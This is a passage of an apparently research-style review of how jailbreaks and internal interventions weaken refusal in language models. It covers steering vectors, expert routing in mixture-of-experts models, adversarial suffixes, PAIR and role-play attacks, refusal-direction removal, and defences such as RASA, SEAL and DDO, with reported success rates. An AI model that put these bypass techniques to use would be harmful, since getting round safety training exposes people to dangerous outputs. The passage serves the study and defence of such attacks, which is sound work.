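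If the overlap caused the harm, removing it should restore safety. Li and colleagues removed the refusal direction from each steering vector, which changes only what the developer adds and leaves the refusal direction in the model's own activations intact. On the five larger models, this reduced the average change in attack success by only 11% to 25%. For example, on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with one template, the average change fell from 20.6 points to 17.4.

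So the overlap predicts most of the harm but causes only a small part of it. Refusal may depend on several directions, and a vector that opposes the best-known one tends to oppose the others too. Li and colleagues also suggest that later layers may recreate the removed component. In either case, an evaluator can use the overlap to decide which vectors to test first, but a vector with no overlap is not necessarily safe.

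### Safer steering vectors

Xiong and colleagues tried to make the compliance vector for Llama-3 8B safer by building a new one from 50 harmless instructions paired with agreement and 50 harmful requests paired with refusals. Attack success on plain requests fell from 36% with the original vector to 5% with the new one, close to the 4% without steering. Under automated jailbreak search, it fell from 93% to 76%, compared with 73% without steering.

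This nearly eliminates the damage, but the test can't show that the vector is still useful, because the unsteered model refused only 2 of the 100 harmless requests. The original vector reduced that to 0 and the safer one to 1. Gemma, with its 18% refusal rate, would have been a better choice.

The remedy also may not work in general. Goyal and Daumé included harmful requests paired with refusals when they made the vectors in the table above, and jailbreak prompts still became more effective on all four models.

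Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, instead learned which direction to remove from the steering vector. They searched for the direction whose removal best restored refusal of harmful requests while keeping the steering effect and not adding refusals of harmless requests. The table gives average attack success rates over three steered traits and seven conditions. Three of those conditions were automated attacks, including PAIR, that were not used to learn the direction.

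| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

The corrected vectors kept 88% to 113% of the intended effect, depending on the model. Refusals of harmless requests rose by at most about 3 points compared with the unsteered models.

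Li and Kasneci conclude that the harmful part of a steering vector is separable from the useful part, but the geometry allows another reading. If the learned direction makes an angle $\theta$ with the steering vector, subtracting the component along it leaves $\sin^2\theta$ of the original vector and adds a new component at right angles, with $\sin\theta\cos\theta$ times the original length. At 45 degrees, half of the original vector remains and the new component is just as long. The learning process can therefore add a push toward refusal as well as remove a push against it. That would explain why both Qwen models ended up safer than they were without any steering. The difference may not matter to a developer, but only the removal of a push against refusal would support Li and Kasneci's conclusion.

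## Whether expert routing and activation steering reach the same refusal signal

Activation steering and routing interventions can both weaken refusal in a mixture-of-experts model, but they may not act on the same internal signal. In June 2026, Marbut and colleagues studied this in GPT-OSS-20B, Mixtral and OLMoE. They could often build an effective steering vector from a single expert's output, but the experts that stood out in routing statistics did not reliably produce the best vectors.

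### Separating an expert from its layer

Activation steering acts on a layer's whole output, which is the residual stream as it enters the experts, $\tilde{x}$, plus the experts' combined output, $m$. The steering vector is a difference between averages, so it splits into two parts:

$$v_{\text{layer}} = \big(\mu^{\tilde{x}}_{\text{harmful}} - \mu^{\tilde{x}}_{\text{harmless}}\big) + \big(\mu^{m}_{\text{harmful}} - \mu^{m}_{\text{harmless}}\big)$$

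The first part bypasses the experts and the second comes from them. Steering with the total cannot show which part does the work.

Marbut and colleagues therefore built a separate vector for each expert. They made the router send every token to expert $e$, recorded that expert's output on harmful and harmless requests, and subtracted one average from the other to get $v_e$. They then let the router choose normally and subtracted the vector from the layer's output $y$:

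$$y' = y - c\,p_e\,v_e$$

Here $c$ is the strength of the intervention and $p_e$ is the probability the router assigns to the expert for the current token. The paper also tests an all-expert version, which subtracts the vectors of all the experts the router selects.

The fixed-location tests used vectors from the layer and token position that worked best for whole-layer steering, while the free-location tests searched for the layer and position. The free search for a single expert covered only experts that the router used at clearly different rates on harmful and harmless requests, so it may have missed better ones.

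The test set was 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. Each model ran under three conditions: no system prompt, a short instruction to refuse harmful requests, and longer safety guidelines. GPT-4o sorted the answers into refusals, full responses and non-responses, and only full responses counted as successes. On a sample of 750 answers, human raters agreed with GPT-4o about 85% of the time on whether the attack had succeeded. Marbut and colleagues ran a compressed copy of GPT-OSS-20B and made it skip its usual reasoning, so the model might behave differently in normal use.

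### What a single expert recovers

The table gives attack success rates. The last column is calculated from the paper's recovery percentages.

| Model | System prompt | No attack | Whole layer | One expert, free location | One expert, fixed location |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | None | 10% | 94% | 73% | 65% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Short | 0% | 66% | 74% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Long | 0% | 83% | 28% | 13% |
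| Mixtral | None | 46% | 92% | 88% | 45% |
| Mixtral | Short | 8% | 77% | 21% | 7% |
| Mixtral | Long | 6% | 77% | 72% | 1% |
| OLMoE | None | 64% | 90% | 91% | 87% |
| OLMoE | Short | 35% | 94% | 79% | 94% |
| OLMoE | Long | 52% | 93% | 75% | 88% |

On average, a single expert's vector achieved 78% of the whole-layer rate at a free location and 54% at the fixed one.

These recovery figures include requests that the models would have answered anyway. Without a system prompt or an attack, OLMoE answered 64% of requests, so an intervention that did nothing would "recover" 71% of the whole-layer rate. Counting only the increase over the unsteered model lowers the two averages to about 73% and 45%. The 45% combines very different results at the fixed location, where one expert recovered over 90% of the increase on OLMoE, a little under half on GPT-OSS-20B and none on Mixtral.

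Marbut and colleagues attribute the shortfall to refusal signal that bypasses the experts. The judge's labels suggest another explanation, at least for GPT-OSS-20B. With fixed single-expert steering, that model refused only 3% of requests across the three system prompts, compared with 9% under whole-layer steering, but 59% of its answers were neither refusals nor full responses. In many of these, the model rambled about the request or how to respond to it. The vector stopped the refusals but also damaged the answers. An incoherent model may be unable to refuse, so the 3% doesn't prove that the vector removed the refusal signal cleanly. Still, the low success rate is only weak evidence that the signal was somewhere else.

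High recovery doesn't show that an expert causes refusal, either. Every expert takes the residual stream as input, so an expert with no role in refusal may pass on a signal that earlier layers added to the stream.

System prompts made the experts' vectors less effective. Across the two fixed-location methods, the paper reports average recovery of 76% without a system prompt and 46% with a safety prompt, although its table gives about 49% for the second figure. Nearly all of the drop came from GPT-OSS-20B and Mixtral. Marbut and colleagues suggest that experts store the refusal behaviour a model learned in training, while attention carries refusal that comes from instructions in the system prompt. Testing this would require isolating attention's contribution in the same way.

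These results also include the unsteered models, with and without a system prompt, that were missing from the Llama-2 comparison. Deleting a system prompt changes only text, so it can serve as a weak prompt attack. On GPT-OSS-20B with the short instruction, deleting the prompt raised success from 0% to 10%, steering raised it to 66%, and doing both raised it to 94%. If the two effects were independent, the expected rate would be 69%, and the two single rates add up to 76%. The combined rate exceeds that sum by 18 points (95% interval about 6 to 30), which is good evidence of a joint effect. In the other five comparisons, the single rates add up to at least 93%, which left almost no room to detect an excess.

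### What routing statistics miss

Marbut and colleagues also counted how often the router chose each expert first on harmful and on harmless requests. A large difference is the usual sign of a "safety expert". But across the nine combinations of model and system prompt, the rank correlation between this difference and the refusal score under the expert's steering vector ranged only from −0.35 to 0.32. In seven of the nine combinations, the expert whose vector was most similar to the whole-layer vector ranked 56th or lower by routing difference.

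On GPT-OSS-20B, vectors from the flagged experts did better than vectors from randomly chosen experts under every system prompt. With no system prompt, their average success was 32%, against 12% for the random experts. On Mixtral and OLMoE they did no better overall, and on Mixtral with the short instruction they did much worse, at 4% against 21%. Routing statistics can therefore help identify steering directions, but not reliably.

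One possible reason is that harmful and harmless requests differ in topic, and *RASET* (2026) reports that routing depends more on topic than on whether the model refuses. Counting only each token's first-choice expert also exaggerates small differences, because GPT-OSS-20B uses four experts per token and gives the first only about 1.1 times the weight of the fourth.

None of this establishes that routing interventions and steering have separate mechanisms. Marbut and colleagues compared a routing statistic with steering directions, but they did not attack the models by changing the routing, either alone or together with steering. Forcing different experts to run could weaken the same signal in the residual stream that steering removes. Steering may also work partly by changing later routing.

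An evaluator could distinguish these possibilities by recording which experts the unsteered model uses and forcing the steered model to use the same ones. If steering still works, it does not depend on changes in routing. A four-arm test of the two interventions would show whether they reinforce each other.

The study combined two steering vectors, each from a different expert in GPT-OSS-20B. The best pair succeeded on 5% of requests without a system prompt and on none with either safety prompt, far below the success rates for single experts. Even with a single vector, increasing the strength did not always raise the success rate, so the pair may have disturbed the model too much. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the two experts share a mechanism.

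### Evidence that a few experts matter most

Disabling experts is a more direct test of whether they cause refusal. *SAFEX* (Lai, Liao and colleagues, 2025) compared plain harmful requests with jailbreak versions of the same requests, and looked for experts that were consistently among the most active on the plain requests but not on the jailbreak versions. Disabling 12 such experts, out of 6,144 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, cut the model's refusal rate from 93.6% to 71.6%. In three other models, disabling between two and five experts cut refusal rates by 20 to 22 percentage points.

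The choice of experts mattered. When Lai and colleagues left out the repeated sampling that made their selection stable, disabling 15 experts in Qwen3 lowered its refusal rate by only 7 percentage points. Even with the stable selection, about three quarters of Qwen3's refusals remained. The study also measured refusals rather than harmful answers, so nonsense may have replaced some of the lost refusals.

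A few experts can therefore matter far more than most, even though much of the refusal behaviour lies outside them. Marbut and colleagues compared harmful with harmless requests, which may pick out experts that detect harmful content, whereas Lai and colleagues compared two sets of harmful requests, which should be better at finding experts that help produce the refusal. In the latter study, a jailbreak prompt alone could shift routing away from these experts. Liang and colleagues also found that a jailbreak prompt alone can shift routing, so the two kinds of attack may partly overlap.

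te Lintelo and colleagues give stronger evidence that routing carries a safety signal. For their defence, MASCing, they trained a small neural network to predict from the router's scores whether a model would respond safely. They then used it to find a limited set of adjustments to those scores. On Qwen3, the adjustments raised the share of multi-turn jailbreaks that the model withstood from 47.2% to 89.2%. Moving the same adjustments to random experts in the same layers gave 45.7%. On Phi-3.5-MoE the corresponding figures were 57.6%, 80.8% and 56.3%.

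The order of the routing decisions also mattered. When te Lintelo and colleagues shuffled the tokens before training the network, the resulting adjustments reached only 57.7% on Qwen3 and 64.1% on Phi-3.5-MoE. A count of how often each expert runs discards that order, which may be another reason such counts predict steering poorly.

### Defences that train experts or change routing

Three defences from 2026, RASA (Liang and colleagues, February), MASCing (April) and SEAL (Meng, Hindriks and colleagues, September), use this structure in different ways. The table shows which kinds of attack each was tested against in its main experiments. None of those experiments applied activation steering to a defended model.

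| Defence | What it changes | Prompt attacks alone | Internal interventions alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RASA | Selected experts, then the router | Yes | No | Yes: jailbreaks with the original routing restored |
| MASCing | The router's scores on prompt tokens | Yes | No | No |
| SEAL | Experts that run on every token | Yes | Yes: fine-tuning and pruning | Yes: jailbreaks with pruning |

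RASA first freezes the router and trains only the experts that successful jailbreaks activate unusually often, teaching them to refuse. It then freezes the experts and trains the router to route jailbreak prompts more like plain versions of the same requests. On OLMoE, training against three jailbreak methods raised the share of safe responses from 10–47% to at least 98% for each method.

Liang and colleagues then forced the trained models to process jailbreak prompts with the original model's routing. A model with ordinary safety fine-tuning fell from 99% or 100% safe to between 54% and 61%, while RASA stayed between 94% and 96%. Much of the safety added by ordinary fine-tuning therefore depended on routing. This suggests that which parts of a model produce refusal depends partly on how developers train it, which might help explain why the three models in the steering study differed so much.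 Liang and colleagues did not report results for plain requests with the original routing restored, so we cannot tell from this test whether the two attacks have a joint effect.

Restoring the original weights of the experts that RASA had trained reduced safety from 100% to 31%, while restoring the same number of random experts reduced it to 92%. This confirms that the new refusal behaviour depends on the experts that RASA trained, but it doesn't show that the original model's refusals depended on them.

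RASA also resisted an automated prompt search designed to avoid the trained experts. The search succeeded 12% of the time, compared with 85% on the original model. RASA was much weaker against adaptive multi-turn attacks, where even an extended version gave safe responses only 45% to 55% of the time. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 17% to 24% on OLMoE and from 5% to 24% on Qwen3 after training against all three jailbreak methods.

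MASCing raised the average share of multi-turn jailbreaks that seven models withstood from 52.5% to 83.9%. Against an attacker that knew about the defence and adapted its prompts to the replies, the share that three models withstood rose from 30.7% to 74.3%. MASCing also lowered scores on general benchmarks by an average of 3.8 points and raised refusals of benign requests by 3.3 points. But te Lintelo and colleagues assumed an attacker who can only send text. The adjustments are separate from the model's weights, so anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave them out.

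Many recent mixture-of-experts models have a few shared experts that process every token alongside the experts chosen by the router. SEAL relies on these shared experts because an attacker can't bypass them by changing the routing. Meng and colleagues trained only the shared experts, at most 0.25% of a model's parameters, to prefer safe answers. This gave limited protection against fine-tuning on 300 harmful examples. After that fine-tuning, the defended models complied with 47% to 87% of harmful requests, compared with 53% to 94% for the undefended ones.

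The abstract also reports an attack success rate of 4.8% for SEAL combined with router defences. In the results, that figure comes from training both the shared and routed experts of one model, then attacking it with plain harmful requests and pruning. With jailbreak prompts, the same model's rate was 48.1%. Meng and colleagues leave tests with actual router defences to future work.

Their pruning attack disables individual neurons that respond differently to harmful and harmless requests. The table shows attack success rates when the attack targets only the routed experts, which SEAL does not train. The last column is calculated and is only a rough guide because the jailbreak and plain prompts came from different sets of requests.

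| Model | Version | No attack | Jailbreak alone | Pruning alone | Both | Independence prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | Undefended | 27.5% | 66.4% | 39.4% | 67.1% | 72% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | SEAL | 15.6% | 57.5% | 14.8% | 56.0% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-MoE | Undefended | 61.3% | 70.1% | 74.2% | 88.1% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-MoE | SEAL | 8.5% | 46.8% | 13.8% | 54.9% | 50% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | Undefended | 20.7% | 53.6% | 48.0% | 58.2% | 70% |
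| GLM-4.7-Flash | SEAL | 2.4% | 33.8% | 25.5% | 62.1% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Undefended | 5.8% | 31.9% | 5.9% | 38.2% | 32% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | SEAL | 1.1% | 24.0% | 13.2% | 49.1% | 33% |

On the undefended models, two combined rates were above the prediction and two were below it, so there is no consistent pattern. SEAL lowered the combined rate on Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-MoE. On GLM, it reduced success with either attack alone by about 20 points but did not help against the combination.

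On Qwen3.5, SEAL made jailbreak prompts less effective but raised the combined success rate from 38.2% to 49.1%. Meng and colleagues note that this model's shared expert is very small and that most of its safety signal probably lies in the routed experts. They suggest that training the shared expert disturbed the routing that signal depended on.

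## Whether prompt attacks work by suppressing the refusal direction

A prompt attack shares a mechanism with direction removal if it works by weakening the refusal direction. Adversarial suffixes and role-play prompts seem to weaken it. Prompts that reword a request to look harmless seem to work differently, and models have more than one direction that controls refusal. Some of the experiments behind these findings only measure activations, so they show correlation but not causation, which experiments that alter activations can show.

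### Adversarial suffixes

Adversarial suffixes are strings, usually meaningless to a reader, that GCG and similar search methods append to a request. Arditi and colleagues studied one such suffix on Qwen 1.8B. They ran 128 harmful instructions alone, with the suffix, and with random suffixes of the same length. In each case they measured the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and the residual stream at the last token before the answer. The similarity was high for the instructions alone and with random suffixes, but the adversarial suffix reduced it to about the level of harmless instructions.

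They also examined the eight attention heads (parallel units within attention layers) that wrote most strongly to the refusal direction. These heads normally attend to the harmful request, but when the adversarial suffix was added, they attended to the suffix instead and wrote much less to the refusal direction.

This evidence is correlational. The suffix lowers a signal that the model needs to refuse, but it might also change something else that matters more. Ruling that out would require restoring the signal with the suffix still in place and checking whether the refusals came back. Arditi and colleagues also caution that they analysed only one suffix on one model.

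Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, provide causal evidence about the route by which a suffix affects the model's answer. They generated 1,200 suffixes for Gemma-2 2B and tried them on 741 harmful instructions. A chat model's input ends with a few template tokens that separate the user's message from the answer. When Ben-Tov and colleagues blocked these tokens from attending to the suffix, nearly all the attacks that had succeeded now failed. Blocking the suffix's other routes made attacks fail only occasionally.

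I find their second test more convincing, because the first hid the suffix from the tokens just before the answer, which is not very different from deleting it. In the second, they copied the attention outputs at the template tokens from a successful attack into a failed attack on the same request, and most of the failed attacks then succeeded. This means the suffix acts mainly at the template tokens, which is also where Arditi and colleagues measured the refusal direction. But the test copied whole vectors, so it doesn't show how much of their effect lies along that one direction.

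Ben-Tov and colleagues also calculated how much of the attention output at the last template token came from the suffix. GCG suffixes contributed more than 1.5 times as much as other suffixes, including a handwritten jailbreak instruction, while the request's contribution almost disappeared. The suffixes that worked on the most requests contributed the most. Suppressing the suffix's contribution at least halved the attack's success rate with little loss of the model's usefulness.

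### Why suffixes transfer

Suffixes often work on requests and models for which nobody optimised them. To find out why, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on each of four models. For every pairing of a request with a suffix, they measured how far the suffix pushed the activation $a$ back along the refusal direction $r$:

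$$\text{push} = \langle a_{\text{request}},\, r\rangle - \langle a_{\text{request + suffix}},\, r\rangle$$

Suffixes transferred more often when they pushed the model's activations further away from the refusal direction, and when the request alone produced a weak refusal signal. Shifts at right angles to the refusal direction also helped predict success, but they mattered less, and their importance varied by model. Similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one explained less than 5% of the variation.

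This is close to the shared-margin model, with the request's own refusal signal as the starting margin and the push as how far an attack lowers it. It might also explain why suffixes made for Llama 3.2 worked on Qwen more often than the reverse. Llama 3.2 is harder to jailbreak, so a suffix that works on it may need a larger push. The analysis is mainly correlational, but Ball and colleagues also used their findings to make suffixes more effective, which suggests that the relationship is partly causal. The shifts at right angles to the refusal direction could reflect a second mechanism.

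### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

A model might represent a request as harmful and still not refuse it. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their refusal direction could represent harm or danger, and mention earlier work in which suffixes barely changed a model's representation of harmfulness.

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured the two signals separately. They took a harmfulness direction from the last token of the request and a refusal direction from the template tokens after it. In Llama-3.1-8B the two directions are closely aligned around layer 12 and come apart in later layers. At layer 27, successful jailbreaks of three kinds looked quite different:

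| Attack | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| DAN, which assigns the model a persona | Present | Suppressed |
| PAIR, in which a second model rewrites the request | Suppressed | Present |
| CodeAttack, which disguises the request as code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

PAIR's prompts succeeded with the refusal signal active, which is hard to reconcile with a single shared mechanism. This result also contradicts the claim by Chua and colleagues, elsewhere in the paper, that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction. The measurements are correlational and depend on the layer. The same three attacks might look much more alike at layer 12, where the directions are hard to tell apart.

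*Revisiting JBShield*, a 2026 study of jailbreak defences, proposes a detector based on how well each layer's activations align with the refusal direction. This detector suits suffix attacks but could miss rewritten requests that leave the refusal signal active.

For role-play prompts there is also causal evidence. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, paired each harmful request with a benign one on the same topic and in the same form. The difference between the average activations for the two sets is a vector, which they call $r$ without role-play and $\delta$ with it. They measured how much of the original difference survives the role-play:

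$$\rho = \frac{\langle \delta, r\rangle}{\lVert r\rVert^2}$$

A value near 1 means the difference is as strong as before, and a value near 0 means little of it is left in the original direction. Across three model families, the difference stayed strong on the tokens of the request but weakened on the template tokens. Where the two outcomes could be compared, the difference was weaker when the role-play had overcome a refusal than when the model still refused.

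A strong signal on the request's tokens would not be evidence about a suffix's effect, because later text can't change the activations of earlier tokens. But in these role-play prompts, part of the persona and scenario comes before the request, so it could have kept the model from detecting the harm.

Chowdhury and colleagues then reversed some of the changes that role-play had made at the template tokens, and refusals returned. Because a strong enough push toward refusal makes a model refuse almost anything, they also applied their edits to the benign requests. They found that one part of a role-play prompt, such as the scenario, could have little effect alone but a large effect alongside the other parts. AIM and the routing change in GPT-OSS-120B might combine in the same way, though nobody has measured this.

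A test on translated requests shows why the check on harmless requests matters. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) describes a vector separating harmful requests that bypassed refusal from those that were refused. Subtracting the vector made models refuse nearly all the requests that had bypassed refusal, while adding it got only 20% to 70% of the refused requests through. The result of adding it is better evidence of how much of the jailbreak the vector explains, because almost any push toward refusal could have produced the result of subtracting it.

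Prefilled answers fit the single-direction account less well. Kwon found that restoring the harmfulness direction early in the answer brought back only some refusals. Refusals rose to 74% on held-out requests when Kwon inserted the internal state from a run in which the model had refused. Kwon concludes that no single direction controls the outcome.

### Several refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by gradient descent instead of subtracting averages. Adding such a direction should make a model refuse harmless requests, and removing it should make the model answer harmful ones with little change to its answers to harmless ones. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found sets of up to five directions at right angles to one another, and mixtures of the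 directions within a set also controlled refusal.

Orthogonal directions are independent within one layer, because removing one, $\hat v$, leaves the component along the other, $\hat r$, unchanged. But a later layer can make the component along $\hat r$ depend on the component along $\hat v$. Suppose an activation has a component of 3 along $\hat v$ and 1 along $\hat r$, and the next layer adds the component along $\hat v$ to the component along $\hat r$. The component along $\hat r$ normally grows to 4. Removing $\hat v$ first keeps it at 1, three quarters less than it would have been.

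Wollschläger and colleagues tested for this by removing one direction throughout the model and tracking the other. They measured cosine similarity at the last token, in every layer, on 128 harmful instructions. When they removed either the usual refusal direction or a new one orthogonal to it, the other became weaker in later layers. They call two directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ representationally independent if this does not happen, so that in every layer $l$

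$$\cos\big(x^{(l)}, \lambda\big) = \cos\big(x^{(l)}_{\text{without }\mu},\, \lambda\big), \qquad \cos\big(x^{(l)}, \mu\big) = \cos\big(x^{(l)}_{\text{without }\lambda},\, \mu\big).$$

They then added a penalty to the search for violating these equations, and still found several directions whose removal produced harmful answers more often than removing random ones. Each new direction tended to be less effective than the last. On Gemma-2 2B, the success rate rose steadily as more of these directions were removed together, and removing four worked better than removing the usual refusal direction. Because these are causal interventions, they show that refusal depends on more than one internal signal in the model.

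Prompts can weaken at least one of these other signals. Wollschläger and colleagues trained suffixes both to suppress the first independent direction and to produce a compliant opening. The suffixes weakened that direction and succeeded 36% of the time, about as often as removing the direction did. However, they reported measurements only for the independent direction. The suffixes may have weakened the usual one too, so the result doesn't show that a prompt can work through the independent direction alone.

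Even if two directions are representationally independent, attacks on them may not succeed independently, because both directions could contribute to the same safety margin.

Other groups have also found more than one direction. Wollschläger and colleagues cite concurrent work by Pan and colleagues, who studied how safety training shifts a model's activations and found one dominant direction and several smaller ones. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares directions for 11 categories of refusal. The cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to orthogonal. Yet steering with any of the directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The paper attributes this pattern to a shared core of refusal features, combined with features specific to each category.

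*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, reported in November 2026, replicated the basic 2024 finding that removing the refusal direction lowers refusal rates and adding it raises them. It also compared open questions about dangerous topics with multiple-choice versions. On Llama-3.1-8B, the refusal direction was more active for the open questions that the model refused than for the multiple-choice ones. On Qwen3-8B, the difference was close to zero and the samples were small. Even a change of format with no adversarial intent may therefore weaken the refusal signal, at least on Llama-3.1-8B.

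### Predicting success on unfamiliar attacks

If all prompt attacks worked the same way, a classifier trained to recognise successful attacks of some kinds should also recognise those of other kinds. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, tested this on 10,800 jailbreak attempts covering 35 attack methods and 300 harmful requests. They trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict whether an attempt would succeed from the model's activations at the last token of the prompt. For each of the ten most successful attacks, they trained probes on data that excluded that attack and then tested them on it.

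The table gives average accuracy, where random guessing would score 50%. MLP and transformer probes can use non-linear patterns, unlike linear ones.

| Model | Familiar attacks | Held-out attack, linear probe | Held-out attack, MLP probe | Held-out attack, transformer probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 70% or more | 47% | 52% | 61% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Over 80% | 62% | 55% | 56% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | Over 80% | 64% | 55% | 62% |
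| Ministral 8B | Over 80% | 79% | 74% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70% or more | 41% | 51% | 48% |

Transfer was poor except on Ministral, which Kirch and colleagues say had no safety fine-tuning. They conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the prompt.

I think the result is weaker than that. A probe can score well on familiar attacks by detecting which attack was used and basing its prediction on how often that attack works. This shortcut fails on a new attack even if every attack uses the same mechanism. Accuracy is also a poor measure here. Kirch and colleagues trained on equal numbers of successes and failures, but the best attack on Llama-3.2 3B succeeded only 14% of the time. If the held-out tests kept each attack's natural success rate, a probe that always predicted failure would have been right at least 86% of the time on that model. Low accuracy could then mean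 that the probe predicted too many successes, even if it ranked the attempts well. Kirch and colleagues say that their results don't rule out a universal feature that these probes failed to capture.

To test causation, they also used the probes to guide changes to the activations. On 100 plain harmful requests, changes meant to make the models safer cut the average rate of harmful answers across the five models from 21.0% to 15.2% with a linear probe and to 4.8% with an MLP probe. The features that the probes detected therefore influence compliance, and a linear direction captures them incompletely. But because these requests contained no jailbreak, the test doesn't establish that jailbreak prompts act through the same features.

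### Whether protecting the direction also stops prompt attacks

If a prompt attack relies on the refusal direction, making that direction harder to disable might also weaken the attack. Abliteration-resistant tuning gives this idea some support, since it nearly stopped prefilled answers without training against them. Two later defences protect the direction in other ways.

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, traces the single direction to repetitive training data. If every example refusal starts with the same word, training pushes the activations for all harmful requests the same way. A quantity called stable rank measures how evenly a set of vectors spreads over different directions. For the first words of the training refusals, it is

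$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{1}{\text{share of refusals that start with the most common word}}$$

The effective number of openings equals 1 if all refusals start alike and 8 if eight openings are equally common. Labunets fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter OLMo model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry prompts, using between 1 and 16 different openings, and compared the versions when each refused about 60% of the time. With more varied openings, the activations spread over more directions, and removing a single direction eliminated fewer refusals. This controlled experiment tests whether uniform openings make refusal easier to remove, but only in one small model with artificial refusals. Labunets did not test removing several directions at once and reported no prompt attacks on the fine-tuned versions, so we don't know whether varied openings also protect against those attacks.

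*Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) presents a method, DDO, that leaves the refusal direction in place and is meant to keep attackers from finding it. DDO edits a few little-used neurons so that they respond to the refusal signal by writing a large decoy signal in an orthogonal direction. An attacker who subtracts average activations to estimate the refusal direction then gets a vector made up mostly of the decoy. If the decoy is ten times as large as the refusal signal, for example, the attacker's vector has a cosine similarity of about 0.1 with the true refusal direction.

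On Llama-3 8B, DDO cut the success rate of direction removal from 85.1% to 1.8%. Adaptive attacks succeeded more often, with an automated weight-editing tool reaching 18% and repeated rounds of estimating and removing directions reaching 65%. The repeated rounds reached 58% against the best of the trained defences. With DDO, the model answered 91.6% of harmless requests that superficially resembled harmful ones, down from 94.8%.

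Muhamed and colleagues also tested DDO and six trained defences against prompt attacks. All figures are attack success rates on Llama-3 8B.

| Defence | Plain requests | Direction removal | GCG | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8% | 85.1% | 27.7% | 55.1% |
| Circuit Breakers | 11.3% | 1.1% | 3.8% | 32.1% |
| LAT | 0.0% | 6.8% | 8.0% | 34.6% |
| ReFAT | 0.0% | 4.4% | 30.6% | 30.0% |
| RepBend | 0.0% | 4.8% | 0.6% | 38.8% |
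| Triplet | 0.0% | 18.1% | 0.4% | 39.8% |
| Triplet-Adv | 25.6% | 7.7% | 22.2% | 43.6% |
| DDO | 0.4% | 1.8% | 1.7% | 37.5% |

Defences that protected against direction removal did not reliably protect against GCG. Triplet was the weakest of the seven defences against removal and the strongest against GCG. ReFAT, which trains a model against attacks on its internal features, blocked the removal attack almost completely but did nothing against GCG. This contrast is weaker evidence for separate mechanisms than it appears, because ReFAT's low attack success rate under removal partly reflects damaged output. With the direction removed, the model's score on a ten-point test of conversation quality fell from 7.4 to 2.5, so it may have stopped giving harmful answers because it could no longer answer well.

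DDO cut GCG's success rate from 27.7% to 1.7%, but it is unclear why. Prompt attacks don't estimate the refusal direction, so a decoy that only misled such estimates would have no effect on them, whether or not they suppress that direction. Muhamed and colleagues suggest that the new neurons restore some of the refusal signal that GCG suppresses. The model could also have become more likely to refuse in general, since DDO's optimisation rewards refusals directly and harmful answers to plain requests became rarer too. Another possibility is that the edited neurons interfere with the gradients that GCG uses to search, in which case suffixes that still work may exist but be harder to find.

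PAIR was the most consistent attack. Every defence reduced its success rate, but none to below 30%, even where removing the refusal direction succeeded less than 5% of the time. This fits the finding that PAIR's prompts hide the harm and leave the refusal signal active, since protecting that signal helps little if the model doesn't recognise the request as harmful.

### A test for one pair of attacks

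An evaluator could settle the question for a given suffix, direction removal and model. The evaluator first records the refusal component at each template token while the model refuses the plain request. Adding the suffix doesn't change the template tokens, so the evaluator can then add it and reset the component at each of them to its recorded value in every layer, using the same operation as in JSON steering.

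The reverse test leaves out the suffix and lowers the component to the level it has with the suffix. A third test removes the direction completely and checks whether the suffix still helps.

| Test | If the suffix works only through the refusal direction | If it works in some other way |
|---|---|---|
| Suffix, with the refusal component restored | Refusals return | Harmful answers continue |
| No suffix, with the component lowered to match | Harmful answers, as often as with the suffix | Refusals mostly continue |
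| Direction removed, with and without the suffix | The suffix adds nothing | The suffix adds successes |

If the suffix raises the success rate from 2% to 60% and restoring the component lowers it to 10%, about 86% of the suffix's effect depends on the direction. The evaluator should also restore an equally large component along a random direction, to check whether any disturbance of that size has the same effect. The model should still answer harmless requests normally when the suffix is added and the component is reset to its value for the same request without the suffix. Repeating the tests with representationally independent directions would show whether the rest of the effect depends on one of them.

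The third test needs a model on which removing the refusal direction often fails by itself. Llama-2 7B with its default system prompt is a good candidate, since removal succeeded on only 22.6% of HarmBench requests. Arditi and colleagues report 34.5% for GCG on the same model. If GCG's suffixes worked only through the refusal direction, adding them to prompts for the model with that direction removed would leave the success rate near 23%. If the two attacks were independent, the rate would rise to about 49%. HarmBench's 159 requests are enough to distinguish these outcomes. The test must use suffixes found on the unedited model, because a new search on the edited one could find suffixes that work in a different way.

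## What an attack success rate measures

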